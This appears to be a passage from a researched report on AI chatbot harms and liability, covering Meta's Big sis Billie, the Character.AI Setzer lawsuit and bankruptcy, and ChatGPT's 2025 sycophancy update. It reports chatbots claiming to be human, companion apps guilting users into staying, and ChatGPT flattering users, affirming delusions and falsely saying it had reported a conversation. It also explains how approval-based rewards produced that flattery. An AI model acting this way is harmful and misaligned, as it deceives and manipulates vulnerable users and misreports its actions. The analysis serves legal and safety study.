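The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* (2025) dates the incident to 25 March, the day of the fall. The editors added the entry on 20 August, six days after Reuters published its investigation. If the family had not shared the transcript, the death would probably have remained an ordinary accident in the official records, and neither database would have included it.

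AIID had applied only the MIT taxonomy to the case. The label "overreliance" correctly describes a man who trusted a chatbot too much, but it leaves out that the chatbot had assured him it was real. Listing the cause as "AI" partly makes up for this. The "overreliance" label also places the case in human-computer interaction, one of the database's smallest domains. "Unintentional" accurately describes the death, but it is misleading about the flirtation, which Meta's rules expressly permitted.

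The OECD monitor's main explanation describes the death as a direct consequence of the chatbot's outputs. Its software also writes a separate explanation for each news article, and these are inconsistent. Most attribute the death to the use of the system. The explanations for the New York Post and TMZ articles state that the chatbot "malfunctioned", in TMZ's case because it claimed to be real and gave an address. Two others refer to "misuse" without identifying anyone who misused the chatbot. Some describe the causation as direct, others describe it as indirect, and the explanation for the Bangkok Post article describes it as both.

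These differences don't affect the label, because the OECD's definition covers all the versions, but they would affect research on causes. Someone who used the explanations to count malfunctions could include or exclude this death depending on which newspaper they read. The monitor carries a warning that its information does not represent the OECD's official views.

The EU AI Act did not apply to Wongbandue's death in New Jersey. Even in Europe, Big sis Billie would probably not have counted as high-risk. The case also lacked the unplanned deviation that defines a serious incident in the Commission's draft guidance, since the persona's behavior was within its rules. The ban on exploiting people's age or disability fits the facts better, but Meta could cite the Reuters tests as evidence that the chatbot treated everyone this way and did not target his confusion.

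### What consumer law could do

Under US law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices even if they involve no malfunction or high-risk system. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if the misleading point is important enough to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

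A chatbot that claims to be real when a user sincerely asks seems to meet this test. Meta would reply that it labelled the persona as AI and that a reasonable adult would know the character was fictional. But the FTC has long held that small print does not necessarily correct a misleading impression. The agency judges a practice aimed at a particular group, such as elderly people, by how it would affect a reasonable member of that group. That standard would help less here, because Meta offered Big sis Billie to the general public.

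The FTC could instead call the practice unfair. It would have to show that the injury was substantial, that consumers could not reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh it. A death is a substantial injury. Whether Wongbandue could reasonably have avoided it depends on which kind of user the agency considers, an average one or one with his impairment.

On 11 September 2025, soon after the Reuters investigation, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began an inquiry into companion chatbots, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). Part of the inquiry was about how companies make money from users' engagement. The FTC sent orders for information to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders did not accuse Meta of anything, because the FTC issued them under its power to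 conduct broad studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose.

The study was mainly about children and was not prompted by concern for confused or lonely adults. In a statement on its launch, Commissioner Holyoak said she had encouraged the agency to examine how companion chatbots affect the relationships, mental health and well-being of children and teenagers. Meta's answers could still be useful to adults, since the same staff and rules may shape chatbots for users of every age.

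As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published the study's findings or brought a case over Big sis Billie. Its later work on AI turned to other issues. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that answer questions. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the proposal as a response to alleged political bias.

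At the end of September the FTC confirmed a wider investigation, reported in CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes it as a broad inquiry into the safety of AI systems. The investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts, so it could in principle cover a chatbot that pretends to be human. But Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) points out that neither broadcaster named every company involved or described the conduct under investigation.

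Wongbandue's family cannot sue under the FTC Act, because only the FTC can enforce it. They would need a claim under state law, probably for negligence or product liability. The lawsuits against Character.AI have begun to test such claims. No lawsuit or state enforcement action over his death appears to be public. New Jersey generally allows two years for a wrongful death claim, so the family may have until late March 2027 to bring one.

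### The gap in Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain already had a regulator for harmful online content, but Parliament designed its powers for social media and search engines. The 2023 Act applies to search services and to services where users share content with one another (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*). These services must protect everyone from illegal content and under-18s from some content that is harmful but legal.

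A conversation with a chatbot may be neither shared content nor a search. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a guide by the regulator that enforces the Act, explains that a chatbot falls outside the rules if it meets three conditions:

- People can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users.
- It does not search several websites or databases for its answers.
- It cannot generate pornographic content.

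In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, a record of House of Lords proceedings, Viscount Colville gives the companion app Replika as an apparent example. Replika writes for one user, who can't forward the content to another user within the service. This privacy helps make companions persuasive, and it also kept some of them outside the law.

The gap became obvious in early 2026, when Ofcom investigated sexualised images made with Grok. Ofcom could act because Grok was built into the social network X, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reported in February that the government would amend the Crime and Policing Bill to require providers of chatbots not already covered to protect users from illegal content.

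On 18 March the House of Lords approved amendments that would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act instead. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, lets ministers do this. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) notes that the Act "only lays the groundwork", because ministers still have to write the detailed rules.

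The government opened a consultation on those rules on 8 December 2026. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the consultation is about how to close the gap, not whether to, and proposes a new category of AI services that Ofcom would supervise. According to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a press release from the culture department (DCMS), the consultation closes on 26 January 2027 and the government will put regulations before Parliament later that year. Providers would then have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, with fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

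Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that two thirds of British adults also use chatbots, and that both adults and children turn to them for companionship.

Yet the new rules would probably not have helped Wongbandue. Big sis Billie was part of Messenger, which lets users message one another, and Ofcom's guide states that the Act covers a chatbot that is part of such a service. It is less clear how the duties apply to messages from the platform's own persona. In any case, the Act protects adults from illegal content, and the consultation is about such content, including child sexual abuse material, fraud and encouragement of suicide. It is legal to flirt with an adult and invite him to visit. A false claim to be human could be part of a fraud, but this chatbot did not ask for money.

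The government has also set up a taskforce on labelling AI content, which will consider what people need to recognise it. The taskforce could recommend clearer or more persistent labels than Meta's, but a chatbot could still contradict its label when a user asks whether it is a real person.

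## Character.AI and the death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, took his own life in February 2024 after ten months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where people converse with artificial characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, whereas nobody appears to have sued over Wongbandue's death. Her lawsuit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, became an early test of whether a chatbot company is liable when the harm comes through a user's own decision.

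### Ten months of conversations

The account below comes mainly from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), in which Judge Anne Conway decided whether the case could go ahead. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, and no trial ever tested them.

Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. He talked to a character posing as a teacher and another posing as a "licensed CBT therapist" (cognitive behavioural therapy), but mostly to characters from the fantasy series *Game of Thrones*. His favourite was Daenerys Targaryen. Some of the conversations were sexual. The Daenerys character asked him to stay faithful and not to entertain "the romantic or sexual interests of other women".

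Within a couple of months he had become withdrawn and quit the school basketball team. He paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. In his journal he wrote that he could not go a day without Daenerys. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know about the app and blamed social media. According to ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*, the lawsuit alleged that he had openly discussed suicidal thoughts with the chatbot.

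On 23 February 2024, Setzer's parents confiscated his phone until the end of the school year. He found it five days later and wrote to the Character.AI character Daenerys that he would come home to her. The character asked him to come as soon as possible. When he asked what it would say if he could come home right now, it answered, "... please do my sweet king". He took his own life moments later.

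Those last messages don't mention death. A filter that searches for words about suicide would probably have let them through, and a stranger might have read them as romantic fiction. They are alarming only when read alongside the earlier conversations, which the app had also processed.

It is unclear how far Sewell was deceived. Garcia alleged that he was too young to understand that Daenerys wasn't real. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that he did know, and that users saw a reminder above every chat that the characters' words were made up. If so, he came to depend on a character that he knew was software, whereas Wongbandue believed that a real woman was waiting for him.

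### How a working product can be defective

Garcia objected to the app's deliberate design rather than to a malfunction, so her argument was stronger the more reliably the app imitated a person. Her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) opens by alleging that AI developers "intentionally design" their systems with human qualities to blur fiction and reality. The characters stuttered, typed "Uhm", and displayed the moving dots that indicate someone is typing. When asked, many of them insisted that they were real people.

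Product liability law has long allowed such claims. A kettle that leaves the factory with a cracked handle has a manufacturing defect, which is a malfunction in the ordinary sense. A kettle built exactly as designed has a design defect if its handle sits where steam scalds the user. Florida's courts mainly ask whether a product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, while courts in many other states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Neither test requires the product to have malfunctioned.

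Garcia's main claims required her to prove different things:

| Claim | What a plaintiff must prove | What Garcia alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The design made the product unreasonably dangerous and caused the injury, however careful the maker was | No age checks, no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and characters with human mannerisms |
| Failure to warn | The maker did not adequately warn of a risk, and this caused the injury | She would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers |
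| Negligence | The defendant had a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the injury | The company released the app although it knew the risks |
| Deceptive trade practices | A deceptive or unfair practice caused actual damage | Characters claimed to be real people or mental health professionals |

Conway let all of these proceed in May 2025. She dismissed only a claim for intentionally inflicting emotional distress, which in Florida usually requires offensive physical contact.

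The duty of care was the hardest part of the negligence claim. Under Florida law, people usually have no duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Garcia accepted that the company never had custody of Sewell. But Florida also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk that they can control, and Conway found that releasing the app could have created such a risk. On this reasoning, the duty begins when a company puts a chatbot on the market, so a victim doesn't have to identify an error to show that the company owed a duty.

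Garcia had some evidence that the risk was foreseeable. Character Technologies' founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had earlier built a language model called LaMDA at Google. According to her complaint, Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to such a model's words. The two men left that year and founded the company. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to license the company's model and rehire both founders.

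Causation would have been harder to prove at trial. The defence could have pointed to Sewell's diagnosed conditions and argued that many teenagers used the app without coming to harm. Hart and Honoré's test gives Garcia a reasonable answer to the objection that Sewell made his own choice, because the decision of a distressed 14-year-old is a poor example of a free and informed act. The failure-to-warn claim relies instead on his parents' decision to take away his phone without knowing what was on it. The defendants argued that Garcia had to show that she habitually monitored her son's technology or read warnings. Conway knew of no authority for requiring this at such an early stage in the case.

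The case is only partly an example of harm without malfunction. Some of the sexual messages may have broken the company's own content rules, and failing to enforce those rules would be a fault to fix. But the missing age checks and the human mannerisms were choices about how the app should work.

### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim. American courts have repeatedly rejected attempts to hold media companies liable for what their audiences did. Conway cited cases about *Dungeons & Dragons* and about a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing. Judges in these cases also held that ideas and images are not products, so a product liability claim would fail even without the First Amendment.

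Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage to decide that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared their characters to those in video games, but in her view they had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. She drew on a 2024 opinion by US Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett. Barrett had asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool itself determines which posts are hateful.

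Free-speech advocates objected to the ruling. FIRE's case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls Conway's analysis "cursory". *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the Washington think tank AEI, argues that the ruling "misses the mark". The defendants' lawyers warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to a news report republished by Middle Tennessee State University. There is also a tension in the ruling. If the First Amendment protects listeners, it is not obvious why they should lose that protection because no human chose the words, since they can still learn from a chatbot's answer or be moved by it.

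Garcia replied that she was suing over the chatbot's design. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* quotes her argument that the defendants built a chatbot they knew, or should have known, "would do these things". *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), by her lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project, likewise describes the core issue as whether the language model is a defective product.

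Conway adopted a version of this distinction, holding that the app is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in it, but not so far as they arise from "ideas or expressions within the app". She relied partly on a Florida case in which a Lyft driver had hit someone, allegedly because the company's app distracted him. The trial court in that case treated Lyft's app as a product because the complaint was about how the app worked, not about any idea it conveyed.

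The distinction works well for age checks, which have nothing to do with what a character says. It works less well for a character's stutter or declarations of love, which would plainly be expression in a novel but in a chatbot also result from engineering decisions that affect millions of conversations. A jury would also have to consider the content of the messages to decide whether the design had caused the death.

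Claims about deception may better withstand a First Amendment challenge, because the amendment gives little protection to misleading statements made to sell a product. Presenting a chatbot as a licensed therapist is more like mislabelling a product than writing a novel. This argument would have had limited use in this case, though, because Garcia never specifically alleged that Sewell believed the therapist character had a licence.

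### A settlement that decided nothing

No appeals court reviewed these questions. On 7 January 2026 a filing in Florida announced "a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims", as quoted by Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. Duffy, reporting for CNN, confirmed that the settlement covered the company, both founders and Google, and that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The settlements still needed final terms and court approval, and the parties did not disclose the amounts.

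In the settlement, the defendants agreed to bear part of the family's loss. But it left open whether a chatbot's output is speech, whether the chatbot's design was defective, and whether that design caused Sewell's death. Other judges may follow Judge Conway's order but aren't bound by it, so later plaintiffs, including those suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, have to argue most of these points again.

Character.AI also added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources, and in 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) quotes the company calling these changes "extraordinary steps". No court had ordered the changes, so the threat of liability may have done more to change the product than any judgment in the case.

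### Injured users in a bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US process that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The costs were probably the larger problem. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, but its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

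A bankruptcy filing suspends most lawsuits against a company. People with unpaid injury claims normally become unsecured creditors, who share whatever remains after lenders with collateral and certain priority debts, including the cost of the bankruptcy itself, are paid. A family that has settled but not received its money is usually in the same position. The terms of the January settlements are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Garcia and the other families had received everything they were owed. The company did not explain in its early court filings how it would treat the remaining lawsuits.

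In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI announced that it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". The buyer in such a sale takes on the product without most of the seller's debts, and creditors seek payment from the sale proceeds instead. The characters could therefore keep talking to users under a new owner with no liability for what they had said before the sale.

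The auction took place at the start of December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform with a bid worth over $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The winning bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), so the two sales would bring in less than $45 million in cash. The company had debts of more than $50 million when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, and it had recently been losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Unless insurers pay or the buyer takes over some debts, injured users seem unlikely to recover everything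 they are owed. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reported that a hearing on 7 and 8 December would decide whether the sales could go ahead.

Google is the obvious alternative source of money. Conway had allowed Garcia to proceed with claims that Google was liable as the maker of a component and for aiding and abetting Character Technologies. Other injured users could try the same arguments, but this would be much harder than suing Character Technologies, because they would have to show that Google substantially took part in building the app or actually knew that it was defective.

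People who do not yet connect their injury with the app are worse off still, because they may miss the bankruptcy court's deadline for claims. A federal appeals court in New York made a limited exception in 2016. General Motors had sold its assets free and clear in 2009 without telling drivers about a dangerous ignition switch, and the court allowed some of them to sue the new company because the old one had known enough about the defect to owe them notice. A user harmed by a chatbot might make a similar argument, though the Delaware court handling this bankruptcy does not have to follow that decision.

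The public argument about the sale was mostly about privacy. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the assets included private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, as well as location data and the risk scores that the company had given to users it flagged. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that state law barred the sale of such data and that nobody could take over the platform without the safeguards that consumer protection and companion chatbot laws require. The buyer, which had existed for one day when Character.AI chose its opening bid of $10 million, had not promised to keep the existing privacy protections after the sale. Character.AI now says the transfer will not include accounts or data belonging to under-18s.

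The objection put the attorneys general partly at odds with injured users, since every restriction on the data could lower the price and leave less for creditors, including those users. The risk scores also bear on liability, because a company that scores its users for risk will find it harder to argue that it could not have known who was in danger. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) had complained that the chatbots' memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

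### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

A design claim needs evidence about the design, and a single transcript provides little. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. (Julian De Freitas, of Harvard Business School, is not the Character.AI founder of the same surname.) Because the user has stated a wish to leave, it is easy to see whether the app works against it.

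The researchers first audited six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times for each app. Two of the researchers checked the replies for six tactics, such as guilt, hints that the user would miss something, and ignoring the goodbye. They found at least one tactic in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing and operates as a public benefit corporation, used none.

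The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. The paper's abstract describes the data as "real farewells", but the people saying goodbye were simulated. Some of the coding is also debatable. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, but friends often say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers then asked 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five messages taken from the audit, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, on a 100-point scale, how much the company deserved to be sued.

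| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Extra seconds spent | Deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 17 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 17 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 63 | 37 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 20 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 0.98 | 43 | 16 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 31 |

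All five tactics kept people talking longer than the neutral farewell, but enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. Hinting at something left unsaid worked by making people curious, while the other tactics seemed to provoke annoyed replies. In a sample of people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so its effect did not depend on a long relationship.

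The most effective tactic, the hint, was also one of the least resented. A company that worried only about complaints and lawsuits would learn to use the hint instead of the grabbing. This is a problem for any law that relies on victims to recognise manipulation and object to it.

Chatting with an unfamiliar chatbot for an extra minute and a half is very different from a boy's dependence on a character over ten months. The participants were paid adults, and the study did not measure harm. Its most useful result for a case like Garcia's might be the one for Flourish. Under the reasonable alternative design test, a plaintiff has to show that a safer version was possible, and Flourish is a companion app that lets users leave without trying to keep them.

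### What the companion chatbot laws regulate

When Sewell died, no American law specifically regulated companion chatbots, and nobody had to report his death to an AI regulator. The AI Incident Database lists his death because of the lawsuit and press coverage that followed.

California and New York have since passed laws on AI companions. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025.

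| | California: SB 243 | New York | China: 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | When a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. For known minors, a reminder every three hours | At the start and every three hours | At first use, at each new login, and when a user seems too dependent |
| Self-harm | A published protocol to prevent harmful content and refer users to crisis services | A protocol to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services | A human takes over the conversation and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
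| Manipulation | No rule | No rule | Bans emotional manipulation and "emotional traps" that lead to unreasonable decisions |
| Dependence | Reminders to take a break, for known minors only | No rule | Providers may not design for dependence and must intervene when they detect it |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Regulators |

New York's law therefore covers only disclosure and self-harm. California's SB 243 does little more, though it also requires operators to take reasonable measures against sexual images and suggestions when they know a user is a minor. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators removed that provision. On the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from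 using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or put agreeing with a child ahead of the child's safety. Newsom feared the bill would amount to a ban on minors using such chatbots.

The self-harm protocols might have helped Sewell, since he allegedly told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts well before his death. A message about coming home would have been less likely to trigger them. None of the American provisions clearly prohibits a character from asking a boy to be faithful to it or telling him not to leave.

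SB 243 does more for compensation. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The plaintiff must show that the operator broke one of the law's limited duties, but not that the chatbot is a product. A company that displays its notices and follows its protocol has a defence to a claim under SB 243 even if its characters send messages begging users to stay, though the user could still sue for negligence or a design defect.

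From July 2027, the law requires operators to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they use. It does not require them to report deaths or injuries. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that the software has become better at detecting distress.

The Chinese draft is the only one of the three to address manipulation and dependence directly. It would also require companion services to make it easy to exit and to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, which would prohibit much of what De Freitas and colleagues observed. But companies might struggle to tell an "emotional trap" from ordinary warmth, and the draft's restrictions on political content would make it a poor model for countries that strongly protect speech. To detect dependence, a provider must also monitor its users'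 emotional state, which would produce the kind of records that the American attorneys general tried to keep out of Character.AI's auction.

### Compensation in Europe

In the European Union, a family like Sewell's could rely on the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive explicitly covers software, so a court would not have to work out from older cases whether product liability law applies to it, as Conway did. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless.

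A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, even if it hasn't malfunctioned. The court must consider its foreseeable uses and the needs of the group it is meant for, so an AI companion aimed at lonely teenagers might have to meet a higher standard than a spreadsheet.

The types of damage the directive covers matter more for harms that come through belief. Besides physical injury, it covers "medically recognised" damage to psychological health, so a teenager who develops diagnosed depression could claim, but not one who drops his friends and his sport for a chatbot without becoming ill. The directive does not cover pure financial loss, which rules out claims by Arup and the restaurant investor.

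Parts of the directive still favour claims about broken products. Courts must presume a defect when a product obviously malfunctions, when it breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question, or when the maker withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose. Someone harmed by a working chatbot can't use the first presumption, and the second is of limited help while the AI Act has so few rules for companion chatbots. Judges can also ease the burden of proof in technically complex cases, which may be more useful.

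The other difficulty resembles the American dispute over ideas. According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case against the Austrian newspaper *Krone*, which had published a column advising readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that its output is information in the same sense. A claimant would answer that the defect lies in software that adapts to each user. The court has not yet decided which argument is correct.

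In 2022 the European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants by letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system produced. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of misleading chatbots may have lost less than it appears, because the proposal's preamble excluded damage that results from a human decision when the AI system only provided information or advice. For the same reason, it would not have helped the restaurant investor either.

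## ChatGPT's flattery and users' delusions: harm spread thinly over many people

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Megan Garcia's lawsuit concerned one boy and ten months of messages, whereas ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. With that many users, a small change in a chatbot's manner can harm many people who don't know of one another, and there may be no single event to record.

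### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Companies can cause it unintentionally. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers first train a model on text and on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, software scores the answer using several "reward signals", and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals may include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

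Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60% of answers that praise their business plans, but only 50% of answers that question them. Praise then gets a higher score, even though no user asked for flattery and some of the plans are terrible. Over many rounds of training, the model can learn to praise plans in general.

People paid to rate answers have a similar weakness. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, as did software trained to imitate their preferences. Other reward signals can counteract this, and OpenAI believes its main signal did so before April 2025.

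### Why the tests passed the update

The April update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal.

OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reported that users had seen it support outright delusions and destructive ideas.

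The company had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Passed, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and did not measure sycophancy |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
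| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI gave more weight to the users than to the uneasy testers. But the trial measured approval, partly through the same thumbs-up ratings used to train the update. A model that had learned to flatter would probably do well in such a trial, so the good result was weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

OpenAI's safety tests also had a gap much like those in the public taxonomies. The company could stop a launch over what a malicious user might do with the model, and it tested answers about suicide and health. But it used its deception tests mainly to track progress, and it had no release test for whether a model was too agreeable.

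OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. It saw the problem by Sunday and that night changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the launch "the wrong call", added sycophancy to its release tests and promised to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a launch.

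### Whether flattery was a malfunction

The April update was a malfunction by OpenAI's own stated standards. The company publishes a Model Spec on how its models should behave, which includes an instruction not to be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, Willison (2025) compared the company's account to an engineer's report on an outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug".

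Yet no part of the system had broken. The model learned what the reward signals favoured, and managers released it after hearing the testers' doubts. OpenAI's mistake was in deciding what to reward and what to test, which in product liability terms looks more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect.

The answer matters less than it might seem, because the worst version was available for only a few days. OpenAI described the version it restored only as "more balanced", and its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. Several of the best-known cases of harm involve conversations from before or after that period. Adam Raine, whose parents brought the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI, died on 11 April, two weeks before the update. The company quickly corrected flattery that was bad enough to embarrass it, but milder flattery, which users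 liked and the company tolerated, is harder to call a malfunction.

### Three weeks of encouragement

In May 2025, after the rollback, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over the next three weeks, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had invented a form of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He had no history of mental illness. Hill and Freedman reconstructed the conversation for the New York Times that August and found that Brooks had asked for a reality check more than 50 times, but ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He gave up the belief after describing it to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

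Adler later analysed the transcript with classifiers that OpenAI had helped develop and made public. In a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages, more than 85% showed unwavering agreement with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was special. The company therefore had tools that could have flagged the conversation as it happened. ChatGPT also told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it could not do. Engineers could treat that false claim as an error to fix, but the steady agreement is harder to classify because each message may be only slightly wrong.

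Other cases rest mainly on allegations in lawsuits. Fortune (2025) reported that the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, allege that ChatGPT intensified the paranoid delusions of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, and directed them at her. Soelberg killed her and then himself in August 2025. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, describes Mariah Hill, who wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, and Garrett Works, who wanted a reliable source of information. Both allege that months of conversations led to psychosis, and both are recovering. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened the delusions he shared with it.

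Unlike the other victims, Adams was not the person whom the chatbot allegedly misled, so she had no chance to leave the conversation or read a warning.

### Adam Raine and the defence of misuse

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and took his own life in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and isolated him from his family. In their complaint, they describe his death as the predictable result of design choices, "not a glitch." They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but nobody intervened.

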